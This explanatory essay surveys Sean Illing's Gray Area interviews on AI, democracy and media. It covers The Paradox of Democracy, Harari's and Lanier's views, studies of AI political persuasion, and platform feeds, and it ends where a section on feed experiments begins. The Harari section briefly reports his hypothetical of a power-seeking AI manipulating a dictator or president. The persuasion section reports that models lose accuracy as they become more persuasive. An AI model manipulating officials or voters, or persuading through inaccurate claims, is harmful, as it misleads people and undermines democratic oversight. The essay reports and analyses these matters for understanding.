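# Sean Illing's Gray Area interviews on AI, democracy and the information ecosystem

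## The podcast and the argument of The Paradox of Democracy

Sean Illing is an American journalist and former teacher of politics and philosophy who hosts *The Gray Area*, an interview podcast from the news site Vox. Several of his interviews, including a September 2024 conversation with the historian Yuval Noah Harari about Harari's book *Nexus*, are about how artificial intelligence and social media affect democratic politics. Illing had already set out his own position in *The Paradox of Democracy* (2022), a history of communication he wrote with Zac Gershberg, a professor of journalism and media studies at Idaho State University. They argue that free speech and open media are a condition of democracy and also its greatest threat. The book is the fullest statement of Illing's own views on media and democracy, though it is not about AI.

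### Illing and the show

Illing holds a PhD from Louisiana State University, taught there and at Loyola University New Orleans, and joined Vox in 2016, according to Talking Biz News. He had also served as a paramedic in the US Air Force. At Vox he wrote interviews and then, with his colleague Jamil Smith, took over the podcast *Vox Conversations*, which Vox relaunched with two episodes a week. Vox renamed the podcast *The Gray Area with Sean Illing* in the second half of 2022, and by December it was rerunning a July episode of *Vox Conversations* under the new title.

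A typical episode is a conversation of 40 to 55 minutes with one guest, often someone with a new book. On its page for *The Gray Area with Sean Illing*, Vox Media describes the show as a "philosophy-minded look at culture, technology, politics, and the world of ideas". In the spring of 2026, Illing's topics included awe, fatherhood, self-forgiveness, AI agents (with the journalist Kelsey Piper) and the Pentagon's targeting software (with Katrina Manson of Bloomberg). Vox also publishes some of the conversations as articles, but these are excerpts edited for length and clarity, so a remark missing from the article may still be in the recording.

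The podcast was still running in late November 2026, with new episodes on Mondays and Fridays. Illing hosted most episodes through late May, but Vox's episode notes name other hosts for every episode from 16 October to 23 November. Other hosts also covered AI and democracy. Christine Emba interviewed Kevin Roose about the race to build superintelligence, and Jonquilyn Hill interviewed the journalist Maria Ressa about social media algorithms and authoritarian power. James Murdoch's company Lupa Systems completed its purchase of Vox and its podcast network in July 2026. *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition* (Katz, 2026) reported that the site then narrowed its coverage to five areas, including "shifting power". Katz's source described the layoffs as unconnected to the sale.

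### Democracy as open communication

In *The Paradox of Democracy*, Gershberg and Illing define democracy first as an "open communicative culture", a society in which people can speak, publish, assemble and try to persuade one another. Most accounts begin instead with institutions, such as the universal vote and a government bound by law, which they consider narrow rather than wrong. Governments and policies come out of the communicative culture, and they may be liberal or illiberal. Gershberg and Illing argue that the direction a democracy takes depends largely on its tools of communication and the passions those tools promote.

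The definition only works if one separates democracy from liberalism, which people ordinarily treat as the same thing. Liberal democracy adds minority rights, the rule of law and respect for election results to majority rule. In *The Paradox of Democracy*, an episode of the Lawfare Podcast, Rozenshtein, Gershberg and Illing (2022) discussed how nothing guarantees that a democracy will be liberal, and how some of the things that make it democratic can weaken its liberal commitments.

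Speakers in an open culture win by convincing people, and telling the truth is only one way to do that. Illing says in a summary of *The Paradox of Democracy* for the Next Big Idea Club that "persuasion, not truth, reigns supreme in a free and open society." Charlatans and honest reformers use the same freedom. This is why Gershberg and Illing say that openness "invites exploitation and subversion from within", and why they think no one can resolve the paradox. A society that excluded charlatans would have to decide who counts as one, and that would make it less open.

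A new medium lets more people speak, or lets speakers reach more people. Gershberg and Illing propose that the more accessible a society's media are, the more susceptible it is to demagoguery, distraction and spectacle. The printing press brought the Enlightenment and the democratic revolutions, but also the partisan chaos that followed them. Radio and cinema created a mass culture and gave European fascists a platform. Television let citizens watch their representatives directly, and politicians learned to perform for the camera. The Paradox of Democracy argues that instability keeps returning because "media continually evolve faster than politics", and that calm periods are the exception.

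The definition of democracy is a choice, so evidence can't refute it, but the rule about access and demagoguery is a causal claim, and it is only as strong as the historical cases that support it.

### Athens and Morse's telegraph

The Greeks had two words for free speech. *Isegoria* meant the equal right of citizens to take part in public debate, and *parrhesia* meant the right to say anything to anyone. In Gershberg and Illing's account, isegoria created the political setting of democracy, and citizens used that setting through parrhesia. The Athenian assembly excluded women and slaves, and despite the right to equal speech, Athenians could vote a citizen into exile, a practice called ostracism. At his trial for corruption, Socrates asked the jurors to ignore his manner of speaking and consider only whether he spoke the truth. They condemned him, and the book suggests he was perhaps the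 first democratic citizen to be "canceled". Illing concludes from the trial that truth does not prevail without rhetoric.

The trial is a slightly awkward example of the paradox as Gershberg and Illing define it, because a democratic jury used its power to silence a speaker, whereas the paradox involves free speech being used to bring democracy down. The trial does illustrate the gap between democracy and liberalism, since Athens had participation and majority decision but no right that protected an unpopular man from the majority. The assembly's vote to replace itself with an oligarchy, also in Illing's summary, fits the paradox better. Athens also had no new medium in the usual sense. Gershberg and Illing count the deceptive techniques of the sophists, the professional teachers of rhetoric, as a new form of communication, which stretches the idea a good deal.

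The telegraph is a clearer example. Samuel Morse opened the line between Baltimore and Washington in 1844 with the question "What hath God wrought?", and hoped that his invention would "put an end to war" by binding people together. It was political from the start, because Morse's team timed the messages to coincide with the party conventions in Baltimore. News that had taken a traveler many hours to carry now arrived in moments. Together with the penny press (cheap newspapers for a mass readership), the telegraph helped spread liberal norms across Europe. It also spread nationalist stories full of nativist fear, which politicians and newspapers found more useful than deliberation. Gershberg and Illing follow this development up to the First World War.

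Seventy years passed between Morse's message and 1914, too long for the sequence of events alone to show how much of the outcome the telegraph caused. Nativism was also already popular in print before the telegraph line existed. In the 1830s, Morse himself wrote anti-Catholic conspiracy theories for the *New York Observer* and ran unsuccessfully for mayor of New York. The case supports the modest claim that a faster medium amplifies whatever people put into it. It gives much less support to the claim that the medium produced the politics.

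### "The media" and the age of liberal democracy

Both authors draw on media ecology, the study of each medium as an environment that shapes thought and politics regardless of its content. Its best-known figures are Marshall McLuhan, who coined "the medium is the message", and Neil Postman, who criticized television. Gershberg and Illing call the field "the master political science", a phrase Ezra Klein took up in his New York Times interview with Illing, *The Mid-Century Media Theorists Who Saw What Was Coming*.

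Illing claims that "the media" does not exist. The word is plural, and he thinks that treating it as one thing hides what matters. In his example of cable news, viewers see Fox News as biased to the right and MSNBC as biased to the left, but both channels share a format in which a host introduces a topic, pundits try to spin it their way, and the program moves on to the next segment. Illing considers this format the deeper bias, one that would remain if either channel changed its politics. The practical advice is to ask what kind of talk a new platform rewards before asking whether what people say on it is true.

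*The Paradox of Democracy* claims that the age of liberal democracy is over, which is a milder claim than the title of its seventh chapter, "The Death of Liberal Democracy", suggests. Illing told the columnist Margaret Sullivan in Vox's *Free speech is essential for democracy. Could it also be democracy's downfall?* (2022) that he would never claim liberal democracy is dead. He said that a long and mostly stable postwar period had ended, in which a "gatekeeping media system managed a norms-driven discourse". Gatekeepers are the editors and institutions that decide what reaches a large audience. Once everyone could reach a mass audience, states and elites lost control of the stories a society tells about itself. Illing's book summary says the norms had worked like "fairy dust" for as long as politicians and the public believed in them.

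Illing's claim is about what people can take for granted. He allows that centrists who hold to liberal democracy can still win elections and pass laws from time to time, which makes his claim hard to disprove. In November 2026, American voters gave the opposition party control of both houses of Congress, but the claim is as consistent with that result as it would have been with the opposite one. A fairer test would be whether losing candidates and officeholders accept results and court rulings without being forced to.

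### What reviewers accepted and disputed

Ophir (2023), a communication scholar at the University at Buffalo, reviewed the book for the *International Journal of Communication* and largely accepted its thesis. He compared the decline of liberal democracy to an autoimmune disease. He also predicted that how other scholars received the book would depend on two disputes.

One disagreement is over the definition of democracy. He expected some scholars to deny that open communication is sufficient and to insist on elected self-government that protects minorities. They have a point, since even Lawfare's introduction to its interview with the authors defines democracy as majority rule and public participation, which is more than open communication. Illing told Sullivan that the distinction matters in practice because people who think fair play is built into democracy are worse at defending it, and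 he accused the Democratic Party of this mistake. Ophir reports that the authors still agree that democracy dies when elected leaders attack open communication itself, by harassing journalists or suppressing protest.

Ophir also expected dispute over technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change and people mostly follow. He noted that the book relies on McLuhan, Postman and the economic historian Harold Innis, all contentious among scholars. Illing's interviews came out before the review, but two of his remarks bear on the charge. He told Sullivan that people can use new media for good or bad ends, and that Facebook "gave us both the Arab Spring and QAnon". On WBUR's *The paradox*, an August 2022 radio program, he said that openness sometimes leads to fascism and sometimes to liberalism, with "no guarantees". The book has a better answer than either remark, an example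 of the same medium having different outcomes. The United States and France both had a fierce partisan press after their revolutions, but the United States survived it while France went into the Terror.

But Illing also told Sullivan that the trouble begins with "the technology that's governing our politics" and may not be fixable. All of these statements fit the view that new media make disruption very likely but leave its direction open. That view is defensible, and Ophir himself suggests that both camps could agree on disruption. But it mostly leaves open what determines the direction, which is the more useful question. Ophir would look for the answer in how people use media. He recommends the approach of the sociologist Elihu Katz, who asked that question instead of how media affect people.

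Arc Digital's *Can the Information Age Handle Democracy?* is warmer about the book but more critical of what it leaves out. The review praises the book's history and its refusal to comfort liberals. It distinguishes the book's argument from the familiar "paradox of toleration", which assumes that a society can clearly identify the intolerant and exclude them. It complains that Gershberg and Illing say little about the political economy of media, meaning who pays for persuasion and why the money goes where it does. Illing's summary does mention that each medium has its own "economic and technological incentives", but the cable news example is about format and hardly mentions owners or advertisers. The neglect of political economy is the most serious gap in the argument as a guide to the present, because companies that sell attention now design much of the format.

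### What the thesis implies for AI

Gershberg and Illing published *The Paradox of Democracy* in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so any prediction about AI is an inference from their argument. Some inferences are easy. Software that writes fluent, well-pitched prose for anyone who asks greatly widens access. By the book's rule, it should help both demagogues and citizens who could never afford a speechwriter, and it should favor persuasion over accuracy when the two conflict. Laws and party habits should lag behind it, and no one should expect to know in advance whether the result will be liberal. AI also makes it cheaper to "flood the zone", a strategy of the Trump adviser Steve Bannon that Illing had written about before the book, which buries the public in more claims than anyone can check.

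Media ecology raises the question of what a conversation with a chatbot rewards, compared with a cable segment or a social media post. Illing described an information space that nobody can contain or control, but a few companies run the most widely used chatbots. If people come to get their news from these chatbots, those companies could become the kind of gatekeepers that the book treats as belonging to the past.

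The argument of *The Paradox of Democracy* is least helpful on language models' ability to compose messages and hold a conversation, which there was no reason to consider when the book was written. The press, the telegraph and television all carried what people had composed, and isegoria was a right of citizens. Harari put this difference between language models and earlier media at the center of his interview with Illing.

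## Harari and Lanier on what AI does to democratic debate

Harari is an Israeli historian who became known for *Sapiens*, a history of the human species. The Atlantic (2024) describes him as revered in Silicon Valley, where Bill Gates endorsed *Sapiens* and Mark Zuckerberg promoted it. His warnings in *Nexus* are about the same industry. He and Illing had already discussed AI and the threats to democracy in The Gray Area's *Yuval Noah Harari thinks humans are unstoppable* (2022), a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. By the time he returned in September 2024, he had written *Nexus*, a history of what he calls information networks, meaning the people, institutions and machines that collect information and share it with one another.

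### Information, agents and large democracies

Illing opened the 2024 conversation by doubting that more information has served the truth. Harari shares this doubt because, in his account, most information is not truth, and its main effect is to connect people. A religion or a currency holds millions of strangers together as long as they believe the same story, whether or not it is accurate. *Nexus* calls the belief that more information leads to truth and wisdom the "naive view" of information. Finding the truth takes work, and the result may be complicated or unwelcome, whereas a fiction can be as simple and flattering as its author likes.

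Harari argues that every earlier information technology was a tool and that AI is an agent, meaning it can make decisions and produce ideas by itself. A printing press copies a book but can't write one or choose which one to print. A language model can write the book, and other software already chooses what people read. Harari calls AI an "alien agent" in Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview for *Noema* magazine.

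Harari describes democracy as a conversation. For most of history, it could include only as many people as could meet and hear one another, so ancient democracies were no bigger than a city. Large democracies became possible only when newspapers, and later the telegraph and broadcasting, let millions of people follow the same debate. Because large democracies depend on information technology, he concludes, a big change in that technology destabilizes them. AI is an especially big change because it adds new speakers to the conversation, such as bots (software accounts that take part openly or pose as people).

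The argument is weakest in its inference from history. Even if large democracies couldn't have begun without newspapers, it doesn't follow that a later medium must unsettle them. Radio reached Britain, the United States and Germany in the same decade, and only Germany lost its democracy. Illing rightly asked Harari whether democracy and the new technology are compatible at all, but the history isn't enough to answer that question. It shows that democracies depend on some means of mass communication, but not which kinds they can survive.

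Illing does not mention *The Paradox of Democracy* in the published text of the interview, but the first step of Harari's argument is very close to the book's claim that persuasion, rather than truth, wins in an open society. Gershberg and Illing see the danger in openness itself, because the demagogue is a citizen using a citizen's freedom. Harari is worried about AI speakers, which are not citizens and have no claim to that freedom. If he is right, a society could limit what machines do in public debate without silencing anyone, and this part of the problem would be easier to solve than the paradox the book describes.

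### The refused loan and the manipulated dictator

Harari's main example of AI as a decision-maker is a bank algorithm that rejects a loan application. When the applicant asks why, the bank can only cite the algorithm's decision, because nobody on the staff can reconstruct how it weighed a huge number of data points. Without an explanation, the applicant has nothing to argue against and no one is accountable for the refusal. Harari worries that the same thing will happen with government decisions, which voters need to understand in order to judge their officials.

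The example conflates explanation with accountability. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the reasons for a refusal and makes no exception for complicated software. A bank that buys a model it can't explain is still answerable for using it. But Harari's point still holds in a weaker form, because the reasons a bank gives may satisfy the law while only roughly approximating what the model did, leaving the applicant unsure what decided the case.

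The same problem came up in April 2026, when Illing interviewed Katrina Manson about Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for bringing AI into warfare. According to Vox Media, they discussed what a "human in the loop" really means. An officer with seconds to approve a target the software recommends is in much the same position as the bank clerk, but with far more at stake.

Harari is more hopeful about democracies when he compares them with dictatorships. An AI seeking power in a dictatorship would need to manipulate only one person, often a paranoid one who hears little honest advice. *Nexus* gives the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what reached him. A democracy has many centers of power. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says an AI that learned to manipulate an American president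 might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and NGOs.

Harari's emphasis was different in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), which warned that AI could "erase many practical advantages of democracy". He argued that twentieth-century dictatorships could not process all the information they gathered in one place, and that AI might let their successors do so. Both arguments could be right, since a dictator might use AI to control his subjects and also come to depend on it too much. But the later argument is more speculative, because it requires an AI that pursues power, or at least behaves as if it did, while the earlier one requires only that rulers use AI for surveillance.

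The checks in a democracy protect it only if they are independent of one another. If the president's staff, the senators, the judges' clerks and the reporters all get their summaries from the same two or three models, then one flaw or bias in a model reaches all of them at once. Harari's comparison leaves out this condition, which matters more as officials and journalists use these models more.

Illing also asked about the point of no return. Harari's examples suggest watching for decisions that people have handed to software and can no longer contest or take back, though nobody could defend a specific date.

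### Lanier's objection

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, came on the show on 31 March 2025 as part of a series on AI. According to UnHerd, he developed the first virtual reality headsets in the 1980s and has worked at Microsoft since 2006. He thinks the usual way of talking about AI, as a new kind of person or a god, is a mistake from the start, and Harari's "alien agent" is an example of it.

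In the Vox text of the interview, partly reproduced in QOSHE's *Will AI become God?* (2025), Lanier says the belief that engineers are creating intelligence is metaphysical. He traces it to the Turing test, which a machine passes by fooling a person into thinking it is human. He asks what other field is built on fooling people, apart from the people who support stage magicians. He argues instead that "there's no new entity" and that AI is a new and sometimes useful form of collaboration between people. Foresight Institute's *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, a later podcast with Lanier, describes this as a collaboration of human data. On this view, a chatbot's answer blends what many people have written.

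Illing pressed Lanier on why it would matter if people preferred to think of AI as a someone. Lanier conceded the question was fair, since people believe all kinds of things and usually do no harm. He answered that a mathematical proof is true even if nobody reads it, but a technology makes sense only if it has a "designated beneficiary", a person it is for. Once engineers treat the machine as someone, they lose sight of that person.

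Harari and Lanier would assign fault for the loan differently. Harari sees a decision that humans no longer control. On Lanier's view, a bank chose a system built from other people's records because the system served the bank, and "the algorithm decided" is an excuse. Lanier's view seems to explain the loan better, but it is less convincing for behavior that nobody chose. If a model does something that neither its engineers nor the millions of people who contributed its training text wanted, calling the result a collaboration doesn't help to predict or stop it.

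That kind of behavior matters more now than it did in 2024. On 27 March 2026, Illing talked to Kelsey Piper, a former Vox journalist now at The Argument, about why AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, differ from earlier chatbots. Vox Media's summary of the episode describes the fear as less about Terminator-style robots than about powerful systems spreading into everything before people are ready. That August, O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* reported that agents generate most web traffic, based on data from the internet company Cloudflare. Traffic is a poor measure of influence, because one agent may load dozens of pages to answer one question. But Harari was largely forecasting when he called AI an agent in 2024, and by 2026 the word had become an ordinary description of commercial products. Lanier denies that agents have aims of their own, which is a separate question.

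### Experiments on persuasion

Two large studies published in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, tested Harari's claim that machines can take part in political conversation and change it.

The *Science* study is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which were instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models given the standard instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and those told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

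GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more so. Adapting the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. The size of the model mattered less than its later training. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from building a model with a hundred times the computing power. They also trained a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, to pick its most persuasive replies. It did as well as an unmodified GPT-4o from August 2024, so an actor without a large budget could do the same.

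The models persuaded people through the number of checkable claims they made. Overall, 81% of these claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem more like a byproduct of producing so many claims so fast than a cause of the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

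In the *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to a short conversation with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. Lin and colleagues note that the effects on candidate preference were larger than those of typical video advertisements.

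Models arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that persuasion by AI can end up "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A campaign could therefore spread inaccuracies without intending to deceive.

Neither study compared the models with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did, using almost 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000, but AI beat them by 4.6 points. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, it also raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers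 from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity.

The reason seems to be speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Participants were also bad at spotting errors. The number of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

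These results support part of Harari's argument. A model can compose a case, answer objections and change minds in a way that no newspaper could. The results don't show that a machine has political aims, since in every experiment the model argued for the side named in its instructions, so Lanier's question about who benefits still applies. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a version of it when they write that if both sides in a contest have the best models, influence may pass to the companies that decide which positions those models will argue for.

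In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, Argyle measures the findings against an ideal in which voters weigh evidence for many views and the better argument wins. Gershberg and Illing never thought democracies worked that way. To them, the 2026 result is less of a break with the past, because the sophists also won by technique. But now anyone with a subscription can use an AI that persuades tirelessly, and it wins by piling up facts, the form of argument people usually recommend as a cure for demagoguery.

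### The case that the fears are overstated

The best-known argument against alarm predates these experiments. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that AI would do little to make misinformation worse. They reasoned that there was already far more of it than people wanted, and that a small minority who sought it out consumed most of it, so a larger supply would mostly go unread. More polished misinformation would make little difference either, they argued, because crude falsehoods already worked on people inclined to believe them. They also doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would add much.

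The experiments support Simon, Altay and Mercier on tailoring. The evidence on their other claims is mixed, because they were mainly concerned with content that people come across, such as articles and fake images, and the experiments suggest that conversation is more persuasive. People also bring their own questions to a chatbot, so their lack of demand for propaganda may protect them less there.

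The effects fade quickly, which is a more serious reason for doubt. In the 2025 British study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found about a third left after a little more than a month. In the longest follow-up, from September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from their attitude experiments five to ten months after the conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, so AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. In the fundraising test, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

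An effect of two points from one short conversation almost a year earlier is still remarkable, and in a close election a campaign would hold the conversation in the last week. But the participants were in paid surveys, and in the election experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Few people would choose to argue about policy with a campaign's chatbot for 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues called this a critical bottleneck in 2025, because the long, dense conversations that work best may also be the hardest to get outside a study. Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes Lin's team as saying that the results "unambiguously demonstrate" an effect on attitudes and voting intentions. That claim is fair, but no one has yet shown that chatbots changed the result of an election.

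### Chatbots outside the experiments

The importance of these findings depends on how often people talk to chatbots about politics. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and that politics is among the subjects they discuss. These users start political conversations themselves, while the researchers paid participants to have them. But the chatbots they use probably haven't been instructed to persuade them, so the experiments' figures don't apply directly. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly also use AI to hold text conversations with voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested.

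Such conversations could leave voters better informed if the chatbot's claims are true. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Because participants could rarely tell the difference, Hackenburg and colleagues expect accuracy to depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models. Lanier would likewise place the responsibility with people rather than with an alien agent.

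## How feeds and platforms decide what the public sees

An algorithmic feed is a stream of posts or videos that software picks and orders by predicting what each user will respond to. Unlike a chatbot, which usually answers a question, it doesn't need the user to ask for anything. Between January 2025 and May 2026, Illing interviewed four writers who together cover how such feeds came about and what they do: Chris Hayes on the sale of attention, Emily Baker-White on TikTok, Cory Doctorow on why platforms get worse, and Tom Nichols on the people who use them. They blame different things, and experiments on live feeds provide evidence on part of the disagreement.

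### Chris Hayes and the sale of attention

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of the Attention Economy*, 2025). This scarcity makes attention worth money. The attention economy is the market in which companies capture people's time and attention and sell it, mostly to advertisers.

Hayes, an MSNBC host, came on *The Gray Area* on 27 January 2025, the day before Penguin published his book *The Sirens' Call*. Weigel (2025), in *Chris Hayes wants you to pay attention*, quotes the book's description of public discourse as a "war of all against all for attention". In The Atlantic's *The War for Your Attention*, Hayes compares the sale of attention with Marx's account of labor. People had always worked and paid attention, but wages let employers buy their work by the hour, and companies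 found ways to measure their attention and put a price on it.

Two days after the *Gray Area* episode, Hayes explained the mechanism to David Roberts, host of the podcast *Volts*, in *Chris Hayes on the attention economy* (2025). He distinguishes voluntary attention, which people give on purpose, as when they listen to a friend, from involuntary attention, which a siren or a crying baby takes before they can decide. Hayes says almost anybody could get the attention of 500 people in a room by screaming, but very few could hold it for an hour. Companies that compete for attention second by second therefore end up grabbing it over and over. He calls this the slot machine model, drawing on Natasha Dow Schüll's research on machine gambling in Las Vegas. Some of the gamblers she studied knew they were losing money and played for the trance.

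Hayes also makes an analogy with food. People will eat almost anything, but a company that wants to feed billions will tend to sell burgers and Coca-Cola, because nearly everyone has an inherited taste for fat and sugar. His claim is about selling at enormous scale, so smaller businesses can still hold attention for longer, such as a podcast with 50-minute conversations about philosophy.

Hayes's account supplies some of the political economy that Arc Digital's reviewer found lacking in *The Paradox of Democracy*. Illing's cable news example showed that a format can have a bias of its own, and Hayes explains why a company would pay for that format. Hayes and Roberts also talk about squirts of dopamine, but Doctorow, in KRDO's *There’s a reason why it feels like the internet has gone bad* (2025), calls the evidence for "hacking your dopamine loops" pretty thin. Hayes's economic argument doesn't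 depend on the brain science, only on the premise that grabbing attention is easier than holding it.

### Emily Baker-White and TikTok

Baker-White covers technology for Forbes and wrote *Every Screen on the Planet*, a book about TikTok. Illing's interview with her came out on 29 September 2025, shortly after Donald Trump signed an order approving a new American company to run the app. The introduction to the published text, The Gray Area's *Why TikTok is so influential*, calls TikTok "the most powerful information platform on the planet". GenForward's *How TikTok Shapes Young People’s Politics* (2026) cites Pew data showing that about 43% of Americans aged 18 to 29 regularly get news on TikTok, up from 9% in 2020. These figures show that the app is important to young adults, but they don't measure how much it influences them.

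Baker-White told Illing that on older platforms, people followed accounts and searched for things. TikTok's founder, Zhang Yiming, believed that information could be delivered to people better than they could find it themselves. So the app starts playing a video as soon as someone opens it, records how long they linger and how they interact, and uses this to choose what comes next without requiring them to decide anything.

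Illing went further, saying the app is "designed to take away agency". Baker-White agreed and added that people don't notice what they are giving up because the product is pleasant. Illing asked whether part of the pleasure was not having to think. She answered that decision fatigue is real, and that people used to be able to stand in a checkout line without doing anything.

They were perhaps too quick to agree about agency, because a TikTok user can still search or close the app. But the user can't compare their feed with the one they might have had. Someone who buys a conservative newspaper knows roughly what kind of selection they are getting and can compare it with a liberal one.

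TikTok's staff can also overrule the software. Baker-White's reporting revealed a practice called "heating", which a summary of her interview on the podcast The Intersect describes as a secret button that can push any video to the top. Doctorow (2023), in *Tiktok's enshittification*, pointed out that a company that manually gives creators an audience can also take it away. EMARKETER's *TikTok ‘heating’ revelation suggests the platform isn’t as algorithmically driven* noted that some videos appear because TikTok wants a particular brand or creator to get more views. The app labels sponsored posts, and EMARKETER asked whether a similar label could work for heated ones.

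Heating complicates the history in *The Paradox of Democracy*, in which gatekeepers lost control once everyone could reach a mass audience. An employee who heats a video is a gatekeeper too, but is less visible than a newspaper editor, whose front page everyone can see and criticize.

It is harder to show that anyone has used this power for political ends. According to Lawfare's review of Baker-White's book, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, used her TikTok account to track her movements, then apologized and fired several employees. That was a serious abuse of data, but it isn't evidence that the company slanted its feed. In 2026 an American group that includes Oracle, the company led by Trump supporter Larry Ellison, took over TikTok in the United States, but concern about control of the app has continued. A writer for Talking Points Memo later complained that TikTok had removed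 a critical video about extremist groups almost instantly and rejected an appeal. The removal could easily have been a mistake by moderation software, but outsiders have no good way to find out, whoever owns the company.

### Cory Doctorow and why people stay

Doctorow, a science fiction author and an activist with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, discussed "enshittification", his word for the way platforms decay, on the show on 20 October 2025. A platform first treats its users well and locks them in. It then makes the service worse for them to please its business customers, and finally squeezes those customers too, to the benefit of shareholders and executives. He told the CNN newsletter *Nightcap*, in the interview that KRDO republished, that Facebook users lock one another in because they care about their friends more than they hate Mark Zuckerberg. Once advertisers had committed too,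 their ads became much more expensive and fraud became rampant.

Doctorow's most detailed example, in Current Affairs' *Cory Doctorow Explains Why Everything is Getting Shittier*, is Google Search. By 2019 Google had about 90% of the market and could hardly grow by finding new users. Doctorow says that company memos from an antitrust case record a struggle over what to do. In his telling, the executive Prabhakar Raghavan proposed removing features that gave people the right result the first time, such as spelling correction and synonym matching, so that they would search twice and see twice as many ads. His colleague Ben Gomes objected and lost, because a company without serious rivals could make its product worse and still earn more. Doctorow identifies a clear motive for Google but offers no measure of how much worse the results became.

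Doctorow blames the platforms' decline on policy, because regulators let large companies buy their competitors. When Facebook bought Instagram, which had 12 employees, for a billion dollars, Zuckerberg wrote to a colleague that users were leaving Facebook for Instagram and that buying it would win them back. To people who say the cause is just capitalism, Doctorow answers that Google was already a capitalist company when its search engine was good, so something else must have changed.

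Hayes thinks fierce competition for attention makes media worse, while Doctorow thinks platforms get worse because they have too little competition. Both can be right, because companies can compete hard for each minute of a person's day while that person still can't leave a platform without losing touch with friends. But Doctorow's view implies that a strong new rival should force the old platforms to treat people better, while Hayes's implies that the rival will be even better at grabbing attention.

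TikTok's rise looks more like what Hayes would expect. It broke into a market that large American companies dominated, and it did so with a feed that was unusually hard to put down. It also depends less on friends than Facebook does, because it works for people who follow nobody. Doctorow's best explanation for why people stay on Facebook therefore doesn't apply well to TikTok. His theory better explains why people can stay for years on a platform they dislike.

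Vox's introduction to the interview, reproduced in QOSHE's *Why every website you used to love is getting worse* (2025), also applies the word to airlines, grocery apps and cars. The broader use makes the article livelier but obscures the mechanism, because airline passengers don't keep one another on an airline the way friends keep one another on Facebook.

### Tom Nichols and the audience

Nichols, a staff writer at The Atlantic and professor emeritus at the US Naval War College, puts much more of the blame on the public. His book *The Death of Expertise* (2017) grew out of a 2013 blog post he wrote after a young stranger online offered to explain Russia to him. Nichols speaks Russian and had studied the country for his whole career.

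Nichols discussed the book with Illing on 22 May 2026. Recall's *Everyone's an expert now* (2026), a machine-made summary of the video, can be used for the topics they covered but not for their exact words. One theme was that someone who announces a crackpot theory in a bar will probably be told by the person on the next stool that it is nonsense, while online the same person can find believers all over the country. Nichols apparently said that he had underestimated loneliness when he wrote the book, and that groups of anti-expert cranks attract people partly by offering them company.

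People who make friends through a theory may lose them by giving it up. Doctorow says the prospect of losing friends also keeps people on Facebook. Correcting only the facts does not replace those friends. When many such groups form, a society can stop agreeing on what counts as evidence, which is harder to repair than a disagreement about any single claim.

In an interview with the newsletter dlitt, Nichols traces the public's rejection of expertise to the late 1960s and early 1970s rather than to the internet. In those years, he says, people went from distrusting experts to thinking they were smarter than the experts. He also blames narcissism and prosperity. Because cars start and tap water is clean, he argues, people forget how much skill both require.

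If Nichols's dates are right, feeds may have amplified contempt for expertise but can't have caused it, much as the telegraph amplified a nativism that was already popular. But prosperity and narcissism are very general causes, and they don't easily explain why the rejection of expertise became central to one major American party, as Nichols himself stresses. Voters of both parties share the benefits of prosperity, such as reliable cars. The conversation also covered real failures by experts and the ruling class, and to the extent that those failures explain the distrust, the audience is less at fault.

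### Experiments that change the feed

Hayes, Baker-White and, to a lesser degree, Nichols assume that which posts people see affects what they think. If it didn't, the medium, the business model, monopoly and the audience would each matter less to politics. Researchers can test this directly by giving randomly chosen people a different feed.

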